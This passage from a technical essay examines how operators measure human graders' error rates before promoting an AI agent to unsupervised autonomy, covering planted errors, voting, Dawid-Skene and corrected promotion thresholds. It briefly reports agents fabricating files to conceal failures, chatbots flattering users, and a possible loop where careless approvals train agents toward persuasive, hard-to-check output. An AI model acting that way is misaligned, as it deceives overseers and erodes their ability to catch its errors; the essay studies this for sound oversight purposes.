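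The Houston cases exposed faults in the procedure. In one, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a box ticked to request fingerprint processing, and the laboratory then added a third check. A planted request could similarly reveal that a grading screen fails to show the independently checked data.

### Whether they make people more attentive

Airports use threat image projection partly to keep screeners alert. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so showing threats more often should help. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) set out this argument in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, but they measured how realistic the images looked, not whether screeners found more real weapons.

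Rhead and colleagues found that the consistency of examination marking in seven subjects was stable from 2013 to 2017, with no sign of gradual improvement. There was no comparison group without seeding, so we cannot rule out that seeding prevented a decline.

In *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help*, crowd workers drew boxes around objects in images, and their accuracy fell as the images demanded more effort. Visible test questions that periodically told workers how accurate they had been were the only standard quality method tried that improved the work. This suggests that feedback matters more than secret testing, though drawing boxes is a very different task from diagnosing a cluster.

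Feedback makes the next measurement less reliable, however, because people remember the answers and can share them. The labelling platform Appen lets its customers hide the answers, so that workers do not know which questions are tests and cannot pass on the solutions, but then workers learn nothing from the tests. An operator can avoid this trade-off by keeping one set of questions for practice with immediate feedback and a separate, secret set for estimating s and f.

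### Planted errors that are too easy

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because the weapon lay at an impossible angle or because no terrorist would have left it in such an obvious place. The share was 65% for weapons on loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons inside bags. Screeners at the airport found 88% of projected threats, which the researchers conclude probably overstates how many real ones they would find. The researchers still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

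A trust gate needs the absolute figure as well as the ranking. The hurried grader described earlier passes 20% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones. If all the planted errors are obvious, the operator will estimate f at 0.20 instead of 0.60. Correcting the 0.85 agent's score with that estimate gives 0.93, which is high enough for promotion to Trusted.

Testing graders on the agent's real errors helps, but operators mostly know about the errors that somebody caught, which are likely to be easier to spot than the rest. Errors revealed by an outage or a failed fix are therefore especially valuable. Rhead and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that too many awkward answers among the seeds would make examiners look less consistent than they are.

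### Graders who recognise the test

People may work differently when they know someone is testing them. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that this happens in crime laboratories, where most proficiency tests are announced. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones.

It is hard to keep tests disguised. Houston's analysts identified 51 of the 901 completed cases as tests, including 31 of 284 in the drugs section. They recognized some by handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, and one by fingerprints on a part of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. To make the tests more realistic, staff began writing with their non-dominant hand and obtained real drugs that the police were about to destroy.

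Graders may recognize a test request from an AI agent because it cites an incident that nobody remembers or metrics that do not match the monitoring system. Careful graders who look up the original data are more likely to notice such a mismatch, so the test can fail to credit the graders who most deserve it. Building test cases from real incidents reduces this risk.

Houston gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts must explain how they recognized the test, which helps the laboratory improve later ones. The reward also made analysts unusually watchful for tests. An operator could instead add a box marked "I think this is a test" and leave out the cases where graders tick it when estimating s and f.

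### A changed error rate and a wrong answer key

Planting test cases, half of them right and half wrong, changes the mix of work that graders see. If one case in five is planted, the share of wrong work in the queue of an agent that is right 95% of the time rises from 5% to 14%. Graders may become more alert, which would help them grade the ordinary work too. But the measured f then applies only while the planting continues. An operator who stops the tests after a good result may be relying on a rate that no longer holds.

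The answer key can also be wrong. In one Houston case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was meant to be pure cocaine, and was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it. Rhead and colleagues suspect the definitive mark when most examiners agree on a different one. An operator should likewise recheck any planted case where several graders disagree with the key. If three of the 60 cases the key labels wrong are in fact right, a flawless grader will appear to have an f of 5%.

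### Testing people fairly

Planted cases raise the same concern about workplace surveillance as review logs do, so graders should know in advance that the tests exist, who sees the results and what happens after a poor one. Somebody other than the graders' manager or the agent's owner should run the tests, as with Houston's separate quality division. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a miss could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A grader who fears punishment for missed errors can fail everything doubtful, which lowers f but also s.

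A single miss means little, because even the careful grader has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 60 errors. A pattern of misses calls for more than retraining. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), exam boards may also check and correct an examiner's earlier marking. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists rescoring, retraining and dismissal as possible responses. For a trust gate, this means re-marking the grader's recent passes before counting them toward another promotion.

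### Majority voting

Some work has no settled answers to plant, or nobody has time to prepare them. The simplest alternative is a majority vote, which, as the earlier example of three graders showed, helps only if each grader already catches most errors. For any three graders who err independently and have the same false-pass rate f, the majority's false-pass rate is

3f² − 2f³

A panel of five strengthens the effect in both directions:

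| f of each grader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (careful) | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% (hurried) | 65% | 68% |

Voting also reduces how often strict graders fail correct work. If three graders each pass 90% of correct work and make their errors independently, a majority vote would pass 97% of it.

A panel that mixes careful and hurried graders is riskier. If two hurried graders join a careful one, the false-pass rate rises from the careful grader's 5% to 38%, because the two can outvote the one who noticed the error. Two careful graders and a hurried one wrongly pass 6% of bad work, slightly more than a careful grader alone, and the panel takes three graders instead of one. An operator should therefore have some evidence of each grader's reliability before giving everyone an equal vote.

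### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that gives more weight to better graders without an answer key. It estimates the right verdicts and the graders' error rates together, because each helps to determine the other. With pass or fail verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess about each case, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out the agent's accuracy, a, and each grader's s and f.
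3. Use those rates to calculate how likely each case is to be correct.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, counting each case as partly correct and partly incorrect according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

probability that the work is correct = a × R / (a × R + (1 − a) × W)

Suppose the careful grader fails a request from the 0.85 agent and two hurried graders pass it. R is the chance of these verdicts if the work is right, and W is the chance if it is wrong. Here R is 0.03 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.029, and W is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 0.34. The probability that the work is correct is only 33%, although the majority passed it.

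Three graders are normally the minimum. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (s and f for each grader, and a). Two graders give only three numbers for five unknowns. Hanada and Futami show that two can be enough if the operator splits the work into two groups with different shares of correct cases. This only works if the graders have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful if, say, one group contains machine-pool requests and the other database changes.

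The operator must also assume that at least one particular grader is better than chance. Otherwise, the data fit equally well if "correct" and "incorrect" swap meanings.

The most doubtful assumption is that graders err independently, given the correct verdict on a case. If an agent answers 1,000 requests and gets 150 wrong, three graders might all pass the 850 correct answers and also 90 wrong ones that look plausible. They would then agree on every request, with 940 passes and 60 failures. The model would estimate the agent's accuracy at 0.94 instead of 0.85 and the graders' error rate at zero, although each grader missed 60% of the wrong answers.

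Chew and colleagues describe an extension called GLAD, which estimates each case's difficulty and each grader's ability. It can help when graders disagree on hard cases, but it cannot detect an error that every grader approved, because the verdicts look the same as those for an easy case with a correct answer.

Planted cases can partly solve this problem. The operator adds them to the data and sets their true verdicts in the third step, so the graders are marked wrong if all three pass a plausible error. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach, combining several methods. It collected 496,377 judgements from 933 medical crowd workers about faults in a set of skin photographs. For each task, it used a few hundred cases with expert answers to give workers feedback and filter out inattentive ones. A statistical model then weighted the remaining judgements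 by each worker's estimated expertise, and medical experts checked a sample.

The model needs many graded requests. To collect 60 errors from the agent that is right 85% of the time, three people would each have to grade about 400 requests, which takes 200 hours in total at ten minutes per verdict. For a small team, planting known errors takes less work and depends on fewer assumptions.

### Adjudication by a further grader

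Two people can also grade each case and send their disagreements to a third, usually someone more senior. Rhead and colleagues describe two versions in examinations. In one, the second examiner is always senior, and that examiner's mark stands. In the other, the candidate receives the higher of the two marks unless they differ by too much. A trust gate should not copy the second version, because if one pass out of two were enough, two hurried graders would let through 84% of wrong work.

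When two of Houston's firearms examiners disagree, they first discuss the case with each other. Of 40 cases where the second examiner worked without seeing the first one's conclusions, eight needed a discussion. All eight ended in agreement, so none went to a third examiner. Agreement after a discussion may mean that one examiner noticed what the other had missed, or only that one gave way, so the original verdicts should stay on record.

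An adjudicator sees only the cases on which the first two graders differ. With two careful graders and 1,000 requests from the 0.85 agent, about 64 go to the adjudicator, and if the adjudicator is always right, the final score is almost exactly 0.85. With two hurried graders, about 89 go to the adjudicator, but both graders have already passed 54 wrong requests, so the final score is 0.90 even if the adjudicator is always right. If the adjudicator is also hurried, the false-pass rate is 65%, the same as for a majority vote of three hurried graders.

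The adjudicator therefore also needs a random sample of the requests that both graders passed. Two hurried graders would be wrong about roughly six in every 100 of these. The adjudicator should see them mixed with the disputed cases and without the earlier verdicts, so that neither the other graders' opinions nor knowing that a case was disputed influences the decision.

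## Writing promotion and demotion rules that allow for grading error

Planted cases and expert checks show how often graders are wrong, but a gate with a fixed threshold doesn't use that information. This matters most after promotion, when nobody approves the agent's actions beforehand.

Suppose an agent at Agent Intent Protocol's Trusted level has a true accuracy of 0.93, and an update to its underlying model cuts that to 0.80. The level's demotion threshold is a score of 0.90.

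| Grader | Average score before the update | Average score after | Chance that a full window after the update falls below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (s = 0.97, f = 0.05) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Hurried (s = 0.99, f = 0.60) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 28% |

The hurried grader masks the regression. True accuracy has fallen by 13 points, but the average score has fallen by only 5 and is still above the demotion line.

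Demotion may not last long either, because the software promotes the agent again as soon as its score recovers. With the hurried grader, about 55% of full windows reach the 0.92 needed for promotion, 28% fall below 0.90, and the rest leave the agent's level unchanged. Without a grace period, the agent would therefore spend between 55% and 72% of its time at Trusted, even though a fifth of its work is wrong.

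### Which line triggers demotion

Agent Intent Protocol's demotion example also differs from its stated rule. The rule sets a Trusted agent's demotion line at 0.90, but the example compares the agent's score of 0.82 with 0.83, the line for Supervised.

If the software followed the example, a Trusted agent could get much worse before losing its level:

| Demotion line | True accuracy at which the careful grader's average reaches it | Same for the hurried grader |
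|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (stated rule) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.83 (example) | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The example's numbers cannot come from a real agent. It gives an accuracy of 0.82 over the last 50 verdicts, which is 41 points, and 0.91 over all 89, which is 81 points. The first 39 verdicts would then have had to earn 40 points, but each can earn at most one.

An operator can find out which threshold the software enforces by giving a Trusted agent on a test cluster 44 correct verdicts and 6 incorrect ones, for a score of 0.88, and checking whether it keeps its level.

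### Repeated chances to pass

A gate that recomputes the score after every verdict gives a weak agent many chances to pass by luck. An agent with a true accuracy of 0.85 needs only one good run of 50 verdicts to reach 0.92.

| Grader | One window of 50 | Rolling window, rechecked over 200 verdicts | One check on all 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 11% | about 71% | under 1% |
| Careful | 6% | about 53% | under 1% |
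| Hurried | 74% | over 99% | about 79% |

The first two figures in the rolling column come from a standard approximation for moving windows. They assume independent verdicts and an agent that has already executed enough actions. Even with error-free grading, this agent would probably reach Trusted within 200 verdicts. It might soon lose the level, but until then it could act without approval.

Weber and Taneja avoid part of this problem by using only non-overlapping windows for promotion checks, though they allow rolling windows for monitoring. With the careful grader, the 0.85 agent would still have a 22% chance of passing at least one of four separate windows of 50. An operator should therefore also set the number of checks in advance and divide the acceptable risk among them. With four checks a year and a total acceptable risk of 5%, each check can have at most a 1.25% chance of promoting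 an agent that is exactly at the limit.

Frequent checks are easier to justify for demotion than for promotion. They will sometimes demote a good agent by chance, but usually the only harm is some extra approvals.

### Requests that nobody grades

Agent Intent Protocol leaves expired requests out of the score. According to its documentation, if an engineer on holiday misses five requests, "the only cost is time", because the agent's promotion merely slows down. That is true if the expired requests resemble the graded ones, as they probably do when someone is on holiday, but not if graders put off confusing requests, which are more likely to be wrong.

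If wrong requests are half as likely to be graded as right ones, the score becomes

a / (a + 0.5 × (1 − a))

An agent that handles 85% of requests correctly will score 0.92 if graders are half as likely to grade the requests it handled wrongly, even if every verdict is right. If graders instead concentrate on complaints and are twice as likely to grade the requests it handled wrongly, its score falls to 0.74. More careful marking would not correct either score, because the error comes from which requests are graded.

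Choi and colleagues show how to work out what a partly graded set can establish on its own. Suppose graders mark 80 of 100 requests and correctly pass 74 of them. The score is 0.925, but the agent could have handled all or none of the other 20 correctly, so its accuracy on the full set is between 0.74 and 0.94.

The operator can solve this by having software pick the requests at random, as before, and making sure someone grades every one. If a request still expires ungraded, the operator can count it as a failure when considering promotion. The same applies to Agent Intent Protocol's reason codes, because a grader who files a wrong diagnosis under an excluded code removes it from the score.

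A team can still use the agent's stated confidence to draw the sample, even if the agent is overconfident. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions into groups by confidence and sampled each group at random. With 200 graded answers drawn from the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because some groups were tiny. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so a small team loses little precision by using one.

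### When approvals become training data

If developers train an agent on the work that people approved, grading errors can change the agent as well as its score. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary is fluent. The approval counts as a success in training, which encourages the agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then find it harder to notice problems in the plans, and their approvals go into the next round of training.

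Of 1,000 requests by the 0.85 agent, the hurried grader passes about 932, including 90 that are wrong. Nearly 10% of the supposedly good examples would be errors, compared with less than 1% for the careful grader. If two-thirds of the agent's errors are subtle, as in the earlier example, 80 of the 90 would be subtle. Training on them could leave the agent with errors that its graders are especially bad at finding.

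This could happen in Weber and Taneja's design. When the supervising professional accepts or corrects an output, the system stores a preference for that version. Human decisions get a weight of 1.0, compared with 0.35 for automatic comparisons in the pilot, and a careless acceptance gets the same weight as a considered one. The stored preferences can influence the agent's output within hours. Once enough have accumulated, the operator can also use them to retrain the model, although the system rejects any update that lowers the model's automatic quality scores.

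Neither paper demonstrates the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and cite evidence for parts of it, such as users preferring chatbots that flattered them and agents fabricating files to conceal failures. They report no experiment in which careless approvals made an agent worse over several rounds of training, and Weber and Taneja's pilot did not test this.

The precautions require little enough effort to be worth taking without that proof. Developers can train only on work that an expert has re-marked, and the operator can measure the graders' false-pass rate again after each round. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

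### A rule based on the corrected score

A better promotion rule corrects the score for the grader's error rates, calculates how uncertain the result is, and promotes the agent only if the lower end of the interval clears the threshold. The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from earlier, (m − f) / (s − f), where m is the measured accuracy. Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance for this estimate when s and f also come from samples. Its square root is the standard error:

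standard error = √[ m(1 − m)/n + a²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)

Here a is the estimated true accuracy, n is the number of ordinary verdicts, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong planted cases. The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the score, in s and in f, respectively. As before, a small s − f magnifies all of them.

Suppose the 0.85 agent has 200 verdicts from one grader, who has also marked 60 right and 60 wrong planted cases. If the samples happen to match the true rates, the results are:

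| | Careful grader | Hurried grader |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard error | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Lower end of the interval | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The lower end is the corrected accuracy minus 1.645 standard errors, which gives a one-sided 95% limit. Neither result comes near 0.92, so the agent stays at its current level. The hurried grader's score of 0.93 would have promoted it under the plain threshold.

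An operator can also adjust the threshold instead of the score, as Feng and colleagues do. They calculate the score that an agent exactly at the limit would get from this grader, then add a margin for uncertainty. With the careful grader, an agent with a true accuracy of 0.92 would average 0.896 and the margin is 0.049, so an agent needs 190 passes out of 200. With the hurried grader, it needs 199.

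| True accuracy | Plain gate (46 of 50), careful | Plain gate, hurried | Revised rule (190 of 200), careful | Revised rule (199 of 200), hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6% | 74% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 98% | 10% | 2% |
| 1.00 | 98% | over 99% | 96% | 40% |

The revised rule stops the weak agent, but it also holds back most good ones. With the hurried grader, even a flawless agent passes only 40% of the time, because the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct work and two failures are enough to block promotion. The rule is this strict because 200 verdicts from such a grader are not good evidence that an agent is better than 0.92.

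The formula understates uncertainty when a grader gets every planted case right. If someone passes all 60 right cases, for example, the estimate of s is 1 and its term in the formula is zero, even though s could easily be as low as 0.95. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial limits (Clopper–Pearson intervals) for very small samples and rare failures. The formula also covers only pass or fail verdicts, so for promotion the simplest strict choice is to count "partial" as a failure in both planted and ordinary cases.

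### How to get a narrower interval

More verdicts help only up to a point. For the careful grader and the 0.95 agent, more than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about s, because nearly all the agent's work is right. Under Choi and colleagues' formula for the best split, this grader should mark about 15 right planted cases for every wrong one. An equal split is still better for checking whether a grader misses errors, so the operator should keep the 60 wrong cases and add right ones.

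With 1,000 ordinary verdicts, 500 planted cases that were right and 60 that were wrong, the 0.95 agent would have about a 75% chance of passing. An expert who made no errors and graded a random sample directly would need only about 390 verdicts to give the agent the same chance.

An expert sample is also more efficient in the smaller example. Suppose the operator can get 120 trusted answers in addition to the 200 ordinary verdicts on the 0.85 agent. The expert can either determine the correct answers to 120 planted cases or grade 120 random requests that the ordinary grader also marks. The middle row below uses Chen and colleagues' formula for prediction-powered inference.

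| Use of the 120 trusted answers | Standard error, careful grader | Standard error, hurried grader |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right and 60 wrong planted cases | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Expert and grader mark the same 120 random requests | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Expert's 120 verdicts alone | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The hurried grader's 200 verdicts add no information to the expert's sample. An operator with such a grader should spend the time on expert grading or finding a better grader. Planted cases are still useful for deciding who should grade, because 120 random requests from this agent would contain only about 18 errors.

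### Error rates after a model update

Correcting a score for grading error can make it less accurate if the error rates come from a different version of the agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that its corrected estimate stays unbiased when the mix of work changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it or how. The paper calls this assumption "mild and realistic".

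*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which a judge's error rates differed greatly between two language models. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Mistral passed Qwen's correct answers at a rate 38 percentage points higher than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

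Human graders may not vary this much between two versions of one agent. But if a new version explains its mistakes more persuasively, people will probably miss more of them. An operator should therefore pause promotions after a model update until graders have marked planted errors from the new version. If an agent already acts alone, the safest course is to require human approval again until a fresh sample clears the threshold.

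### Choices that the formula leaves open

A single score can hide poor work on a rare type of request. Suppose 90% of an agent's requests concern machine pools, where its accuracy is 0.96, and 10% are database changes, where it is 0.60. Its overall accuracy is 0.924, enough for Trusted. Weber and Taneja avoid this by granting autonomy separately for each skill. Agent Intent Protocol lets agents label their requests by type, but its documentation describes separate accuracy figures for each type as a future feature.

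Scoring each request type separately requires more data. If graders mark ten random requests a day, only one will be a database change, and 200 verdicts on that type will take 40 working weeks. The operator can grade more of the rare type or leave it under human approval.

The cost of each mistake should determine how much proof the operator demands. Promotion makes sense when the probability that the agent is below standard is less than

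cost of a needless delay / (cost of a needless delay + cost of a wrong promotion)

If a wrong promotion is 19 times as bad as a delay, that probability is 5%. The 5% in the revised rule is slightly different: it is the risk of promoting an agent exactly at the limit. The chance that a promoted agent is below standard also depends on how many weak agents apply.

When wrong promotions do more harm than delays, demotion should require less proof than promotion. The operator can demote an agent when its corrected score drops below 0.90, without waiting for the whole interval to fall below that level. For the hurried grader, a corrected score of 0.90 corresponds to a raw score of 0.951, so three failures in 50 trigger demotion instead of six. After the update that cut true accuracy to 0.80, this rule would demote the agent after a full window 83% of the time instead of 28%. However, it would also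 demote the 0.93 agent in 29% of windows, up from about 1%.

A person should approve each promotion, as in Weber and Taneja's scheme. In Agent Intent Protocol, an administrator can raise the ceiling manually to similar effect. If the person who decides sees only a score of 0.93, they have no more information than the software. They should also see the interval, the number of expired requests, each grader's results on planted cases and any recent change of graders.

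Some actions should keep a fixed limit on autonomy whatever the agent's score, such as changes to the sensitive machine pool in Agent Intent Protocol's example. Accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much harm they do, and an agent with a true accuracy of 0.97 would still get 30 of 1,000 deletions wrong. Human approval alone is weak protection for irreversible actions, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Backups and a delay before deletion also help because they make mistakes reversible.

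Promotions should also stop when a grader fails their test. For example, the operator could use the earlier cut-off of four missed errors in 20, and resume promotions once someone has re-marked the grader's recent passes. Demotions should continue in the meantime, because if a lax grader reports many failures, those failures are probably real.

### Operational outcomes as a second signal

Outcomes such as outages, reversed changes and repeat requests can reveal errors that graders missed, as support tickets did for the AI interviewer. They are especially useful for checking work that graders passed. Of 200 requests from the 0.85 agent, the hurried grader passes 18 wrong ones and the careful grader passes one or two. If a third of wrong requests later cause visible problems, the operator would see about six such cases under the hurried grader and usually none or one under the careful grader.

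A month without visible problems is weaker evidence than a visible failure, because many errors never cause a visible problem and others cause one too late to prevent a wrong promotion. Outcomes are therefore better used to block a promotion or trigger a demotion than to justify giving a system more freedom.

The operator also has to check what an outcome measure counts, because it may partly reflect the reviewers' own judgement. Agent Intent Protocol records a success rate for each agent, although its stated promotion rule does not use that rate. In the walkthrough, reviewers deny 3 of 25 requests and the other 22 succeed. The denied requests count as failures, so the success rate is 0.88, and a reviewer who approved everything could raise it.

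### AI graders as a second signal

A language model can grade every request without getting bored, but organisations usually validate it against human labels. If people labelled carelessly, an AI grader scores higher in validation when it repeats their mistakes.

Suppose an operator tests two AI graders against the hurried grader's verdicts on 1,000 requests from the 0.85 agent. One matches all of the hurried grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The other is as accurate as the careful grader but matches only about 88% of them. An operator who chose by agreement would pick the less accurate one. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that their statistical test carries any bias in the human labels into the result.

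The more accurate AI grader would still be very useful for finding cases to recheck. It would fail about 111 of the requests that the hurried grader had passed, and an expert who reviewed those would find 86 of the hurried grader's 90 false passes. With GPT-5.5's error rates on exam questions with images (s = 0.84, f = 0.40), the expert would have to review 189 requests to find 54 of the false passes.

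Both calculations assume that the AI grader and the human make errors independently, so the expert still needs to see a random sample of requests that both passed.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that automated verdicts can reduce the number of human labels an evaluation needs if the judge is accurate enough, and that the corrected estimate then has lower variance than one from human grading alone.

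Many judges do not meet that condition. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. They compared the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's error rates with the number needed to grade the answers directly. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. These figures assume that automated verdicts are unlimited and that finding right and wrong examples costs nothing, so real savings would be smaller. When they included the price of running the judge, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

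High overall accuracy did not make a judge useful. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

Feng and colleagues derive a similar condition for deciding whether an agent's error rate is below a limit. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the limit is 8%, a judge as reliable as the careful grader needs an (s − f)² greater than about 0.67, and has 0.85. A judge like the hurried grader needs more than 0.83 but has only 0.15. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually did better than their own test, especially with poor judges, but their test shows the operator which kind of error the judge makes.

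Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to make better use of a small set of human labels. Their method estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate. The ranges keep the estimate from drifting to unlikely values when labels are scarce, but they introduce some bias if a true error rate is outside its range.

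The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were fewest. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction has about the same effect as adding 40% more labels. A team with 100 expert verdicts would get roughly the precision of 140, provided the verdicts are right.
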